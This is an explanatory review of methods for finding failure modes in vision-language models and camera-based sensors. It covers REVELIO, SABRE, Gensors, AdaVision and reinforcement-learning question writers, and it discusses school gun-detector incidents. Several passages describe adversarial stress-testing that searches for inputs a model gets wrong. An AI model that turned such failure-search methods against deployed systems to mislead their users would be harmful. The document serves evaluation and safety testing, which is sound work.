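The particular bugs from 2022 and 2023 are mostly of historical interest, since few people today would build a sensor on ResNet-50, a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels. The main change in 2026 is that most newer tools test multimodal models, which, like a sensor's model, answer questions about an image. Yu and colleagues still work with classifiers.

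This change brings the tests closer to what a camera owner needs, but it makes the right answer harder to determine. The label "fly" is right for any picture of a fly, but the answer to "Is the child at risk?" depends on everything in the scene. Many of the best models also run only on their makers' servers and charge for each question, so a search that uses 1.4 million images per comparison is now too expensive.

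REVELIO deals with both problems by having people describe the possible scenes in advance. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied it to driving and household hazards in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* ("VLM" stands for vision-language model, another term for a multimodal model). For the household tests, they listed 33 conditions, including a toddler standing, open scissors on a counter, a tipped glass and a covered electrical outlet. They also wrote rules about which conditions can occur together and which answer is correct. For example, if a scene has broken glass on the floor and a barefoot toddler, the correct answer to whether the child might get cut is "yes".

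REVELIO generates five images of a combination of conditions and asks the model the relevant question about each. If at least 60% of the answers are wrong, the combination counts as a failure mode. The 30 driving conditions allow about a billion combinations, and the budget of 1,000 questions covers only 200 of them.

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, 2023) addressed the same problem of too many combinations by testing a small selection that covers the conditions almost evenly. REVELIO instead uses the answers so far to choose what to test next, and can do so in two ways.

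The first is beam search. REVELIO tests single conditions, keeps the five most promising, adds one more condition to each in every permitted way, and tests the results. It repeats this until the combinations contain up to five conditions. If it kept only the highest failure rates, it might end up with five variations on scissors, so it subtracts a penalty for similarity:

value = failure rate − *λ* × greatest overlap with a combination already kept.

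The overlap is the number of conditions two combinations share, divided by the number of distinct conditions across both. Suppose REVELIO has already kept "scissors and toddler". The model fails on "scissors and knife" 80% of the time, and that combination shares one of three conditions with the one already kept. It fails on "tipped glass and stove" 60% of the time, with no shared conditions. With *λ* set to 1, their values are 0.47 and 0.60, so REVELIO keeps "tipped glass and stove".

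Beam search only extends combinations that already score well, so it can miss a bad combination whose parts look harmless. The second method therefore uses half the budget for beam search and then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the failure rate of each untested combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A procedure called Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of failure rates from these predictions, and REVELIO tests a combination with a high rate in that draw. It then updates the model and draws again. A combination with a low predicted rate but high uncertainty will sometimes get a high draw, so REVELIO can still test it.

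By default, Chaudhary and colleagues use a Gaussian process that predicts a failure rate by adding up a separate contribution from each condition. It can learn that scissors and toddlers each cause errors, but it can't represent two conditions that cause errors only together. This is a limitation because their own results show that conditions interact. In the driving tests, an obstruction caused far fewer errors when a traffic cone was also present.

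Both methods still found many more failure modes than random testing did. When Gemini 3 Flash answered with medium reasoning, 10.5% of the driving combinations that the second method tried were failure modes, compared with 1.5% of random ones. For household scenes, beam search found more, at 13.2% compared with 0.5% for random combinations.

As a stricter test, Chaudhary and colleagues checked whether the failures recur. For each model, they took the ten combinations with the highest failure rates and generated 20 new images of each. Across the eight model settings, 79 of the second method's 80 driving combinations failed at least 80% of the time, but only 26 of its 80 household combinations did. Beam search did worse on household scenes, where 10 of its 80 combinations failed that often.

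This gap arises partly because the household search usually found fewer than ten failure modes, so the lists probably included some milder cases. Chance also contributes, because a model that errs on 20% of images of some scene will still get at least three out of five wrong about 6% of the time. Among 200 such scenes, about a dozen would look like failure modes. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried ten images per combination within the same total budget, which meant testing half as many combinations. Beam search then found no household failure modes for Gemini.

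The images also differ. In the driving tests, a simulator places an obstacle at a known distance, so the researchers know what is in the scene. The household images come from an image generator, which may not produce the intended scene. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these images, and the model had answered 21 of them wrongly according to the rules. In 4 of the 21, the image did not show the intended scene (for example, a tipped glass had no visible spill), and in another 7 the label was debatable, so just over half of the apparent errors were doubtful.

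All 7 debatable cases showed a toddler near a covered outlet, which is not a shock risk under the rules. In several, the reviewers could not clearly see the cover, so a cautious "yes" was reasonable. Yet the paper's examples of failure modes include a child near a covered outlet, which Claude Haiku labeled a shock risk. The example may be valid, but a search would pick out this sort of combination if the generator drew outlet covers badly.

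Once someone has written the conditions and rules, each search runs unaided in three to four hours. Chaudhary and colleagues call the need to write them the main limitation of their work, though they consider the effort modest compared with labelling thousands of images. A parent wouldn't do this for one camera, but a company that sells cameras could write a list of household conditions once and reuse it for every model it considers. The searches would find only failures that involve conditions on the list.

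### Questions that a model has already failed

SABRE starts from a written description of a type of test, such as "show familiar objects with the wrong number of parts", and a format for the answers. A language model turns the description into detailed plans for individual pictures, each with a question and an expected answer. Image generators and editors then produce the pictures. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used SABRE to create 1,000 questions about 600 images that conflict with ordinary expectations. They include a toaster where a laboratory would have a microscope, a furry mug, and a chair with five legs. Some questions are about things the picture can't show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the correct answer is "unknown".

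For feedback, SABRE has Gemini 3.5 Flash answer every question and filters out those it gets right. The rest include real failures along with badly drawn pictures, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Lan and colleagues state that the filter measures difficulty, not validity, so a person must inspect every remaining question. The reviewer can correct the question or answer, reject the picture, or mark a faulty area for an image editor to redraw.

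This takes more labour than REVELIO needs once its rules exist, and the labour grows with the number of questions. But every picture in the finished test has passed a human check, which is the most direct way to deal with wrong labels. Human checking works less well for details that a reviewer might also miss, such as one extra object in a crowded scene.

Six multimodal models scored between 17.8% and 31.3% on the finished test. These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because SABRE had removed the questions that Gemini found easy. The other five models played no part in the filtering, so their low scores are better evidence that the difficulty is shared across models. Some of the scoring is also strict. For swapped objects, a model sees the picture before and after the change and must answer four yes-or-no questions correctly to earn any credit. Random guessing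 would succeed in about 6% of cases, but the models averaged 4.2%, so they must have been making the same kinds of mistake repeatedly.

Lan and colleagues made 20 more counting tests from real photographs to check whether the artificial look of the generated pictures was causing the errors. Gemini answered 30% of them correctly, compared with 26% for the generated pictures. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because with 20 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. An image editor had also altered the photographs to change the number of parts, so problems with the editing could still have caused some of the errors.

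Other recent tools train the question writer instead of filtering its output. *FuzzingRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the question writer for questions that the model under test gets wrong so that it gradually produces more of them. The tested model's accuracy falls from round to round. Falling accuracy is ambiguous by itself, because the question writer can earn the same reward with questions that have no good answer. Jain and colleagues, who also use reinforcement learning, found that training led their question writer to produce more failures and more varied ones, but slightly reduced the share of its questions that were valid.

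Gemini earned full credit on 52% of SABRE's cases with strange materials, tying for the best result of the six models, even though every question in the finished test derives from one that Gemini had answered wrongly. It scored zero on swapped objects. Reviewers' corrections may account for some of the successes, since repairing a picture or answer key can turn a failure into a success. Gemini may also have answered some unchanged questions correctly the second time, because filtering on a single answer per question also keeps questions that a model gets wrong only some of the time.

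## What kinds of failure do generated edge cases reveal?

REVELIO and SABRE each produce a list of questions that a model answered wrongly. A parent whose sensor has classified a dangerous room as safe also needs to know what caused the error, because a badly worded question, a dark corner and a model that can't count each need a different fix.

The most useful examples come from the study of Gensors, in which 12 people at home each built one sensor for desk clutter and another for dangers to a toddler. They used Gensors for one and a plain prompt for the other. Liu and colleagues describe roughly a dozen failures, only one of which clearly came from a test that Gensors suggested. Generated criteria exposed some others, and people noticed most of the rest while watching the sensor assess their own rooms. These examples illustrate the paper's themes, so they don't show how common each kind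 of failure is.

| Cause | Example | What revealed it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | The model can't tell apart stacked objects of similar colour | Suggested test | Spread the objects out or move the camera |
| Specification gap | The owner counts a tidy stack of books as clutter, but the model doesn't | Ordinary use | Reword the criterion or add a picture |
| Missing requirement | No criterion covers open power outlets | Generated criterion | Add the criterion, then test it |
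| Invented content | The model reports a stuffed animal on a desk without one | Ordinary use | Compare the answer with the frame, or try another model |
| Limit of the view | The object is outside the picture or too small in it | Ordinary use | Move the camera or add another |

A missing requirement is a specification gap, and invented content is a detection error in which the system reports an object that isn't there. They have separate rows because people find and fix them differently.

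### Misread objects

One participant found a failure through a test that Gensors suggested. Her sensor had a criterion for the number of objects on her desk, and Gensors suggested stacking some of similar colour. When she did, the sensor had trouble telling them apart, especially where one object hid part of another.

A second participant, working on toddler safety, liked the suggestion to partly cover a coin. Liu and colleagues report the test but not whether the sensor detected the coin. This example shows that Gensors can suggest a sensible edge case, but it isn't evidence of a failure.

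This test should start with the coin uncovered. If the camera covers 70 degrees and takes pictures 1,280 pixels wide, a 2 cm coin three metres away is only about six pixels wide. The sensor might miss it even with nothing on top, and a user who tested only the covered coin would wrongly blame the cover.

The study's results date from 2024 and come from Gemini 1.5, which Google has since retired. Later evaluations suggest that the weakness persists. *CAPTURe* (2025) tests whether models can count objects when some are hidden. The models it tested, which date from early 2025 or before, did poorly whether or not any objects were hidden. They improved substantially when given information about the visible objects, so hidden objects were only part of the difficulty. For a desk sensor, this casts some doubt on any criterion that depends on an exact count, whether or not the owner stacks things.

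Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model, also failed most of SABRE's counting questions, although SABRE selected them for difficulty. Stacks are still worth testing on a current model, but the 2024 result doesn't show how well that model will do on a particular desk.

### Answers that the owner disputes

One man's sensor reported an uncluttered desk although a stack of books of different sizes stood in the middle. He had expected his criterion for a "chaotic and disorganized" desk to flag the books, but the model had classified the stack as organized, which is a fair reading of those words. He added that stacks of dissimilar books count as chaotic, attached a picture, and got the result he wanted. Another participant's criterion for non-work items flagged a mug and a flower, and he had to explain that both belonged on the desk permanently.

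With the plain prompt, one correction could create another gap. A participant's sensor first counted her phone, pens and keyboard as clutter, so she exempted them. She then wrote that empty food and drink containers did count, but the sensor flagged a single container, so she added "One glass is not a problem."

She also wanted the sensor to monitor the part of the desk "between here and the keyboard". Rephrasing didn't help, so she deleted the prompt and started again. Someone sitting at the desk would know where "here" was, but the model received only words and frames. Zensors avoided this problem by letting users circle part of the image. A strip of coloured tape across the desk might also mark the area for a model.

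The participants found all these gaps by comparing the sensor's answer with the desk in front of them. A suggested test could also expose such a gap if the owner and the model judged the resulting scene differently. "Stack books of different sizes neatly" would have been a good test. The owner still has to check the result, because "organized" isn't a wrong answer by any general standard. REVELIO compares answers with rules written in advance, so it could count that answer as correct and search elsewhere.

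### Hazards that nobody listed

Many participants did not think of uncovered power outlets until Gensors generated a criterion about them. For the desk sensor, it generated "Usable Area", which checks whether there is free space to use without moving things. Participants found this compelling because it presented messiness in a way they had not expected. They made these discoveries before a sensor had given any wrong answer. Without the outlet criterion, a sensor could have evaluated every other criterion correctly and still reported that a room with uncovered outlets was safe.

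Examples-Diff, the feature that turns two groups of pictures into criteria, helped with harder cases. One participant's criteria did not separate several borderline desks consistently, and he had run out of ideas. From his pictures, Gensors proposed checking whether the objects seemed randomly placed and whether the desk felt chaotic and disorganized. He felt that his sensor then distinguished the borderline desks more consistently. But the "chaotic and disorganized" wording had failed to flag the stack of books for another participant, so a generated criterion that helps one user can still miss cases that matter to another.

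One participant thought the suggestions were "too easy to say yes to", which might distract people from working out their own preferences. For example, someone who accepts a criterion about non-work items may get alarms about a favourite mug.

A sensible new criterion may also depend on something the camera can't show clearly, like the outlet covers in some of REVELIO's images. A parent who adds the outlet criterion should therefore test it with the cover on and off, keeping the camera in its normal position and the child elsewhere.

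### Things that are not there

A sensor with a plain prompt reported a stuffed animal on a desk that had none. Its owner added "Ps: I don't have stuffed animals" to the prompt. She and another participant wanted the system to draw a box around whatever it had detected. The box would have helped show whether the model had misread a real object, such as a crumpled scarf, or hallucinated the animal on bare wood.

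In another case, the Examples-Diff tool compared a participant's bedroom pictures, reported a difference involving a toilet that wasn't there, and generated a criterion about whether its lid was closed. The participant's sensor had made no mistake, so the remedy was to reject the criterion rather than change the sensor. A toilet in a bedroom is easy to recognize as an error, but a more plausible invented detail would be harder to catch.

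When a sensor invents a plausible detail, the error can also reveal a case missing from the user's prompt, as a generated edge case would. A third participant's sensor labeled his bedroom unsafe because a toddler might fall out of the open windows. The windows were shut, but he considered the danger realistic and changed his prompt to cover it.

Newer models still invent objects. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,170 picture-question pairs. On questions about whether objects exist, GPT-5.2 was wrong 14.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. The comparison between the two is shaky because the measure penalizes long answers, and when Zhou and colleagues checked answers claim by claim, Gemini did not seem substantially more likely than GPT to invent things. Upgrading doesn't reliably reduce these errors.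 Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, got 14% of the existence questions wrong, compared with 9.5% for its predecessor.

Zhou and colleagues then had a program alter the pictures and questions to provoke more errors, and the error rates rose. The altered prompts averaged about 17 times the original length, and few people would write that much for a home camera. Other changes are closer to home use, such as giving the model several copies of a picture at reduced quality, because Gensors also sends several similar frames at once.

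Giving a model several images at once causes additional errors. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy on questions about objects across several images. The best were Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.4% and GPT-5 at 63.1%, both from 2025. Some of the questions are designed to mislead, so a sensor given three nearly identical frames probably has an easier task. If the sensor reports an object that isn't there, a user can send one frame instead of three and see whether the error disappears.

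### One alarm, several possible causes

The output reveals little about what caused the alarm about the open windows. The model may have mistaken clean glass for an opening, which is a detection error. It may have seen that the windows were shut but reasoned that someone could open them. In that case the prompt had a specification gap, because it left unclear whether possible dangers count. Or the words "toddler" and "bedroom" may have led the model to report open windows regardless of the picture.

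Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, offer a method for separating causes like these, which is to change either the picture or the words and keep the other fixed. Their test has 124 artificial scenes, each containing an object that looks out of place. They first ask whether the object is there, then repeat the question with two closer views of the same scene. If the model now finds the object, it had trouble seeing it. The score for this is

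perception ability = 100 − average percentage of objects missed in the two closer views.

Wang and colleagues also keep the full picture and put a false remark before the question, saying that the speaker suspects, believes or is certain that the object is absent. If the answer changes, the remark caused the change, because the pixels are the same. They also run the reverse check, removing a typical object from the scene to see whether a model will claim that it is present. A second score combines both checks and is higher for models that stick to the evidence.

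The two scores can move in opposite directions. The larger version of LLaVA-v1.5, an older open model, scored higher than the smaller one for perception ability (78.3 compared with 67.9) but lower for resisting misleading words (14.0 compared with 21.8).

The owner of the windows could adapt the method in four steps:

1. Ask only "Is the window open or closed?" in a new criterion. If the answer is "closed", the model can recognise a shut window, and the original prompt probably needs a sentence about possible dangers.
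2. If the answer is "open", move the camera closer and ask again. A change to "closed" suggests that the first picture showed too little detail.
3. If the answer is still "open", hang a blanket over the window. A model that goes on reporting an open window is inventing it. If the report stops, something visible in the glass, such as glare, was probably the trigger.
4. Open the window. If the sensor gives the same answer as before, the criterion can't distinguish open from shut and is useless as it stands.

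The first step is informative but not conclusive, because a direct question may make the model look more carefully than it did when it raised the alarm. Each step also needs repeating several times, since the model's answers can vary between runs.

One participant could not fix a similar problem. His sensor kept labeling his desk clean although there was an empty can on it. His plain prompt defined clutter as including "clothing accessories like hats and food waste like soda cans". He suspected that the model required both, so he changed "and" to "or". The sensor then labeled the desk cluttered for a while, but not consistently. "I have to debug if it's my wording or the model misfiring," he said. He could have kept the original wording and put a hat beside the can. If the sensor had then reported clutter, the "and" would have been a likely cause, although he would also have needed to test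 the hat alone. If the sensor had still labeled the desk clean, he could have asked it directly whether there was a can.

The results from *DO-Bench* are also relevant to the clause about stuffed animals. Telling a model that something is never there might suppress a false report, but it might also make the model deny the object when it does appear. This hardly matters for a toy on a desk, but it would matter a great deal if a parent wrote "my windows are always shut" to stop the false alarm. An instruction to report a window only if it is visibly open is probably safer because it contains no claim about the room, though Wang and colleagues did not test that wording.

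### Outside the picture

Liu and colleagues noticed that camera placement, field of view and image quality affected the sensors. Most participants used their laptop's built-in camera, which is poorly placed for judging the desk underneath it. Better wording can't help a sensor detect an object that the camera doesn't capture.

The view can also change during use. Liu and colleagues imagine a sensor that times someone's painting practice. If a pet walks in front of the lens, the sensor may report that the painter has stopped. They suggest that a model could infer that the session is continuing from its recent outputs and the fact that painting usually takes a while. The same inference would delay the correct answer when the painter does leave, so a user should test both cases.

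Ideally a sensor would report when it can't see, but Gensors labels every criterion as a pass or a fail. Models may not report this either. In the part of Zhou and colleagues' test where a model should decline to answer, Qwen3-VL-8B failed 98% of the time and its predecessor 88%. A user can check a sensor by covering the lens. If a toddler sensor labels a black picture safe, it will probably do the same when a cushion blocks the camera.

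A school shooting in Nashville shows how serious this limit can be. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School shot and killed another student in the cafeteria, wounded a second and then killed himself. The school's gun detection software, made by Omnilert, gave no alert. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), Omnilert said there were cameras at the location, but the gun did not appear in view of any camera running the software. The company has since recommended enabling detection on all eligible cameras where feasible.

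A test generated from the question "Is anyone holding a gun?" would probably vary how the gun looks, for example by having a hand partly cover it. It could still have revealed the gap in coverage if someone had run it in that part of the cafeteria with a dummy weapon and noticed that no alert came. A more dependable test is to walk through the whole building with the dummy and record where the detector responds. Liu and colleagues found tests of this kind too generic in their pilot trials, but a large installation needs one.

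### False alarms in schools

Omnilert's detector made the opposite error at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on 20 October 2025. It reported a gun, but the student had a bag of chips, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025) reports that armed police handcuffed and searched the student, Taki Allen, who said he had been holding a Doritos bag with "two hands and one finger out".

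The detector made the first mistake, but people quickly caught it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal still reported it at 7:17 to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first police officer arrived at 7:23. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that the principal did not know about the cancellation.

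In November 2026, four students were suing the school system, the police and Omnilert, among others. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes their complaint as alleging that officers drew their guns and handcuffed all four.

A generated test could plausibly have covered the detection error. Harmless objects held like a gun are an obvious difficulty for a gun detector, and a tool that accounts for how people hold things might well generate tests with a phone, an umbrella or a snack. It would be unlikely to generate this exact bag and evening, but a tester could find the weakness without them.

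Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration. Nobody can tell from one alarm which of these mattered. To find out, staff could hold the same bag the same way in daylight, then repeat the evening test with a plain bag, and again with the fingers in a different position. They would have to warn the reviewers and the police first.

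Testing the detector alone would not have revealed the second mistake. The school needed a drill in which the safety staff cancel an alert and someone checks whether the principal finds out. Baltimore County Public Schools has since promised to add reminders about these signals to its annual scenario-based training.

Human review doesn't always catch a detector's errors. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, a ZeroEyes detector mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into lockdown. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police. A generator could probably produce a test with long, dark musical instruments if its input specified that the camera would be in a school. The tester should also send the footage to the analysts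 without telling them the answer, because both the model and the analysts have to identify the object correctly.

Unlike with Gensors, the company sets the question these detectors answer, and the school can't reword it. The incidents also don't provide an error rate. Omnilert's system runs on more than 7,000 cameras in Baltimore County, and nobody has published a count of the harmless objects it correctly ignored. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who studies gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that their success in real settings is still unknown.

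Reports of mistakes by home cameras are often too vague to identify the cause. A 9to5Google reviewer who used Google's Gemini features for a couple of weeks concluded that they make too many mistakes. Android Authority found early users divided over the accuracy of Home Brief, Google's daily summary of camera events, with one calling it "spot on". For each mistake, someone would need the saved frame, the exact prompt and the model's explanation to tell whether the model misread an object or the request was badly worded.

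## Do people test better when edge cases are generated for them?

Only one of the failures that Liu and colleagues describe from their study of Gensors clearly came from a suggested test. That case shows that suggestions can help, but not that people test better with them than without them. Showing that would require having people test both ways and comparing how many failures they find or whether their conclusions are right. Gao and colleagues did this for AdaVision, which searches web photographs for a vision model's failures. Liu and colleagues mainly asked people how building and testing a sensor had felt, so the evidence for home sensors is weaker.

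### Two sensors in fifty minutes

Liu and colleagues recruited 12 people from their own institution, including product managers, software engineers and user researchers. They wanted tech-savvy people who might be the first to build such sensors at home. The participants joined from their homes and received a $40 gift card.

Each person first did a 30-minute tutorial on both tools. They then spent 25 minutes on a desk clutter sensor and 25 minutes on a toddler safety sensor, using Gensors for one and a plain prompt editor for the other. Liu and colleagues varied the order of the tools and sensors and gave the plain editor the same history of past frames and answers as Gensors, which made the comparison fairer.

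For the toddler sensor, participants had to imagine being new parents, and some said they knew little about parenting. This may have made the suggestions look more useful than they would be to a real parent, who might think of uncovered outlets without help.

Afterwards, participants rated both tools on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What participants rated | Gensors | Plain prompt | Difference | Significant after correction? |
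|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the sensor | 6.26 | 4.5 | 1.76 | Yes |
| Understanding what the model can detect | 6.08 | 4.17 | 1.91 | Yes |
| Thinking through and communicating requirements | 6.42 | 4.17 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Ability to test the sensor | 6.25 | 4.95 | 1.30 | No |

Two of these averages are probably slight misprints, since 12 whole-number ratings can't average 6.26 or 4.95. The nearest possible values are 6.25 and 4.92, which would change nothing important.

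### The rating for testing

The last row matters most here, and it is the only one without a significant difference. Liu and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance because each additional comparison is another chance of a fluke. With four comparisons, it normally lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. With only 12 people, a real improvement of 1.3 points could easily miss that threshold, so the result does not show whether Gensors helped people test.

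People also felt fairly able to test with the plain prompt, and they rated it higher on this question than on any other. Both tools let them rearrange the room and see how the sensor's answer changed. They often started with an extreme, such as a very cluttered or spotless desk, then added or removed objects until the case was borderline. One man put a cutting knife on the counter of a kitchen that his sensor had classified as safe.

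Tests like these mostly change the right answer, but Gensors' suggestion to partly cover a coin keeps the right answer the same and makes it harder for the model to reach. Liu and colleagues observed that people using the plain prompt tended to overlook tricky visual situations and subtler failures. Some participants also said they would have found it difficult to come up with the suggested scenarios themselves. This is the study's best evidence for suggested tests, and it fits the "tunnel vision" a designer described in the earlier formative study. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many people said this, or how many failures anyone found with either tool.

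Even a significant difference would not have shown that the suggested tests caused it, because participants rated Gensors as a whole, including its separate criteria, generated criteria, example pictures and Examples-Diff. When they rated the features individually on a five-point scale, they scored generated criteria (4.58) and the option to write their own (4.42) higher than the suggested tests.

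One man's difficulty with the plain prompt suggests that separate criteria may be just as important for testing as generated edge cases. He wanted his sensor to detect things that might fall on a toddler, so he placed a board on the edge of the bed. The sensor kept reporting that the room was safe without addressing that part of his prompt, and he never found out how the model had evaluated it. He had thought of a good test himself, but he needed a separate answer for that clause, which Gensors would have given him.

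The ratings also don't measure whether the sensors worked. One participant said of changing a single criterion in Gensors, "It's easier to be confident." That confidence is only useful if the sensor has improved, and Liu and colleagues do not report running the finished sensors on a common set of scenes. A better experiment would give everyone Gensors but hide the suggested tests from half of them. The researchers could count the failure modes each person found and test every finished sensor on the same 20 rooms with known hazards.

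### Twice as many failures

The user study of AdaVision comes closer to that design. Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and industry who had all taken at least a graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen of them tested an image classifier on bananas and brooms, and another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs. The remaining eight tested a captioning model on scenes that a visually impaired person might encounter in a kitchen or an elementary school.

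Each participant completed two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, in random order and on different categories. They used the full tool in one round and, in the other, a version without the suggested topics, the searches based on earlier failures and the automatic sorting of results. They could still search for photographs and see the model's answers in the reduced version, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the three adaptive features, but not the effect of each one.

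People found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive features, and the increase was significant for all three kinds of model. They also rated the work as less difficult, at 3.05 out of 5 compared with 4.10 without the features.

A count of failures can exaggerate the benefit, because ten photographs of snow-covered stop signs count as ten failures but show only one failure mode. The number of failure modes is a better measure. With the adaptive features, 12 of the 40 people found at least two failure modes, and only one person did without them. Some of these failure modes would be hard to guess. The classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons, and reported these objects when they weren't there.

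Even with the full tool, 28 of the 40 found no more than one failure mode. This isn't a poor result, because the researchers had deliberately chosen strong models and a strict definition of failure, but it suggests that 20 minutes of assisted testing will usually miss many failure modes.

In a separate experiment without participants, Gao and colleagues compared the two ways of searching on 12 fixed topics, and one of the researchers labelled the first 100 photographs from each. Searching near earlier failures again turned up more failures, once there were a few to work from. This supports feedback-guided generation more strongly than it supports Gensors, whose suggestions come from general knowledge about what makes a scene difficult. A household also has to stage every scene by hand, so it would get through far fewer tests in 20 minutes than someone looking at photographs.

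### Half an hour with a language model

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) studied people who audit language models, which means searching systematically for harmful or incorrect behaviour. The paper's tool, AdaTest++, uses a language model to write the tests. Users can request tests in plain words, fill in templates based on the strategies of experienced auditors, or ask for more tests like the ones they select. Six employees of a large technology company each used it for 30 minutes. Three tested a program that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, and three tested a bot that answers questions.

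Participants found 0.83 failures a minute on average. Users of the tool's predecessor found between 0.6 and 2, though on simpler tasks. The language model generated about 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot. People can clearly make good use of generated tests, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they did better than they would have alone. Rastogi and colleagues call for quantitative research on what each part of the tool contributes.

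The recordings show more about how people's testing changed during the half hour. At first, the people testing the bot relied on personal experience. One had a children's maths textbook nearby and asked simple maths questions, much as the owner of the pizza blanket had tested his sensor with whatever was on the coffee table. Later, they took more ideas from the generated tests. One person came across a wrong answer about the legal drinking age in Texas. Another noticed that the bot sometimes answered a question by repeating it, and started a new category for these answers.

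Participants created 27 categories, only two of which overlapped, so one person's session covers a small part of what there is to find, even when everyone uses the same tool. The two people who created the most categories relied heavily on the generated suggestions and checked the answers carefully. This is encouraging, but two people are too few to show that the suggestions caused the variety.

The bot ran on the same language model that wrote the tests. A model can therefore write tests that it then fails, even if it is bad at predicting its own weaknesses. It only has to write the Texas question, and a person can catch the wrong answer by checking it. The same should be true of Gensors.

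Generated tests can also reinforce a mistaken hunch. Two participants who were looking for arithmetic errors did not save the questions that the bot answered correctly. A third wanted to know whether the classifier was biased against Mormons and requested sentences that showed such bias. The classifier could reasonably label those sentences negative because of their content. Neutral sentences about Mormons would have shown whether mentioning Mormons was enough to cause a negative label.

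### Convincing descriptions, wrong conclusions

Finding failures is only useful if people draw the right conclusions from them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether they do with 15 computer science students who had some knowledge of machine learning. The students looked at groups of 20 photographs in which a model had to detect an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. For each group, they described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

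Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, had assembled most of the groups from images on which the model made many errors. For comparison, other groups were random samples of the model's errors. The students did not know how each group had been made.

The researchers then checked each description on a new sample of matching photographs. They counted it as correct if

accuracy on the object in general − accuracy on photographs that fit the description > 20 percentage points.

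They could find enough matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among those 136, descriptions were correct 73% of the time when students had seen Domino's groups, 49% with PlaneSpot's and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was significant.

Domino did much worse in Gao and colleagues' comparison with AdaVision, where a strong classifier rarely failed on new photographs that matched Domino's captions. The two results are compatible because people rather than a program wrote the descriptions here, and the model was much weaker. It missed between 17% and 42% of the objects, depending on the category, so there were larger weaknesses to find.

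The students found both tools' groups about equally easy to describe, and easier than random errors. Yet PlaneSpot's groups did not lead to significantly more correct descriptions. Descriptions that fitted more of the images were also no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools' groups.

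Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the tools select for errors. Suppose a model detects 80% of giraffes, whether or not there are zebras nearby. A tool might show 20 photographs of missed giraffes, most of which happen to include zebras. A viewer would naturally blame the zebras, even though they don't affect the model's detection rate. Several students asked to see more images, and the researchers suggest that future tools look for examples that contradict the user's explanation.

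Students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the tools' groups. For 30% of the groups, each student gave a different explanation.

These results are a reason for caution about Gensors' high rating for understanding the model, because the students found some groups easy to explain but got the explanation wrong. Participants may well have understood the model better with Gensors, since they could see an answer for each criterion. Liu and colleagues could have checked by asking them to predict the sensor's answers to new scenes.

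### Too easy to say yes to

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people about how they informally try out language models. They most often used tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side, and 83% were interested in tools that would make the process more structured or automated. The respondents were volunteers from social media and only 6% were non-technical, so their answers may not reflect what households want. The survey also doesn't show that such tools improve people's testing.

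Itzhak and colleagues then built an automated system that rewrites standard programming tasks to suit a particular user. When they compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B for an imagined beginner, one model's share of wins rose from 3% on the original tasks to 77% on the personalised ones. Rewriting the tasks without personalising them raised its share to only 6%. Language models wrote the new versions and judged the answers, so the results may not match what real beginners would prefer. But they show that the choice of tests can reverse a conclusion, which is a problem for anyone who accepts generic suggestions without checking whether they fit.

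The participant who thought Gensors' generated criteria were "too easy to say yes to" was right to worry. Accepting an irrelevant criterion changes what the sensor treats as a problem and leads Gensors to suggest tests for that criterion, which is worse than losing a few minutes to an irrelevant test.

Suggested tests may lead people to stop testing too early. Someone with eight criteria gets 16 suggested tests and may think 16 correct answers are enough, even if several of the tests are near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues don't report whether people with suggestions came up with fewer tests of their own, but they noticed that participants sometimes tested on a narrow range of examples. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, half the participants wrote few or no tests by hand.

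Another participant in the Gensors study first wrote several of her own criteria for her desk, including one about whether objects covered most of the view, and asked for generated ones only after running out of ideas. This order should reduce both risks. Users could follow it with tests too, by trying their own before they open the suggestions.

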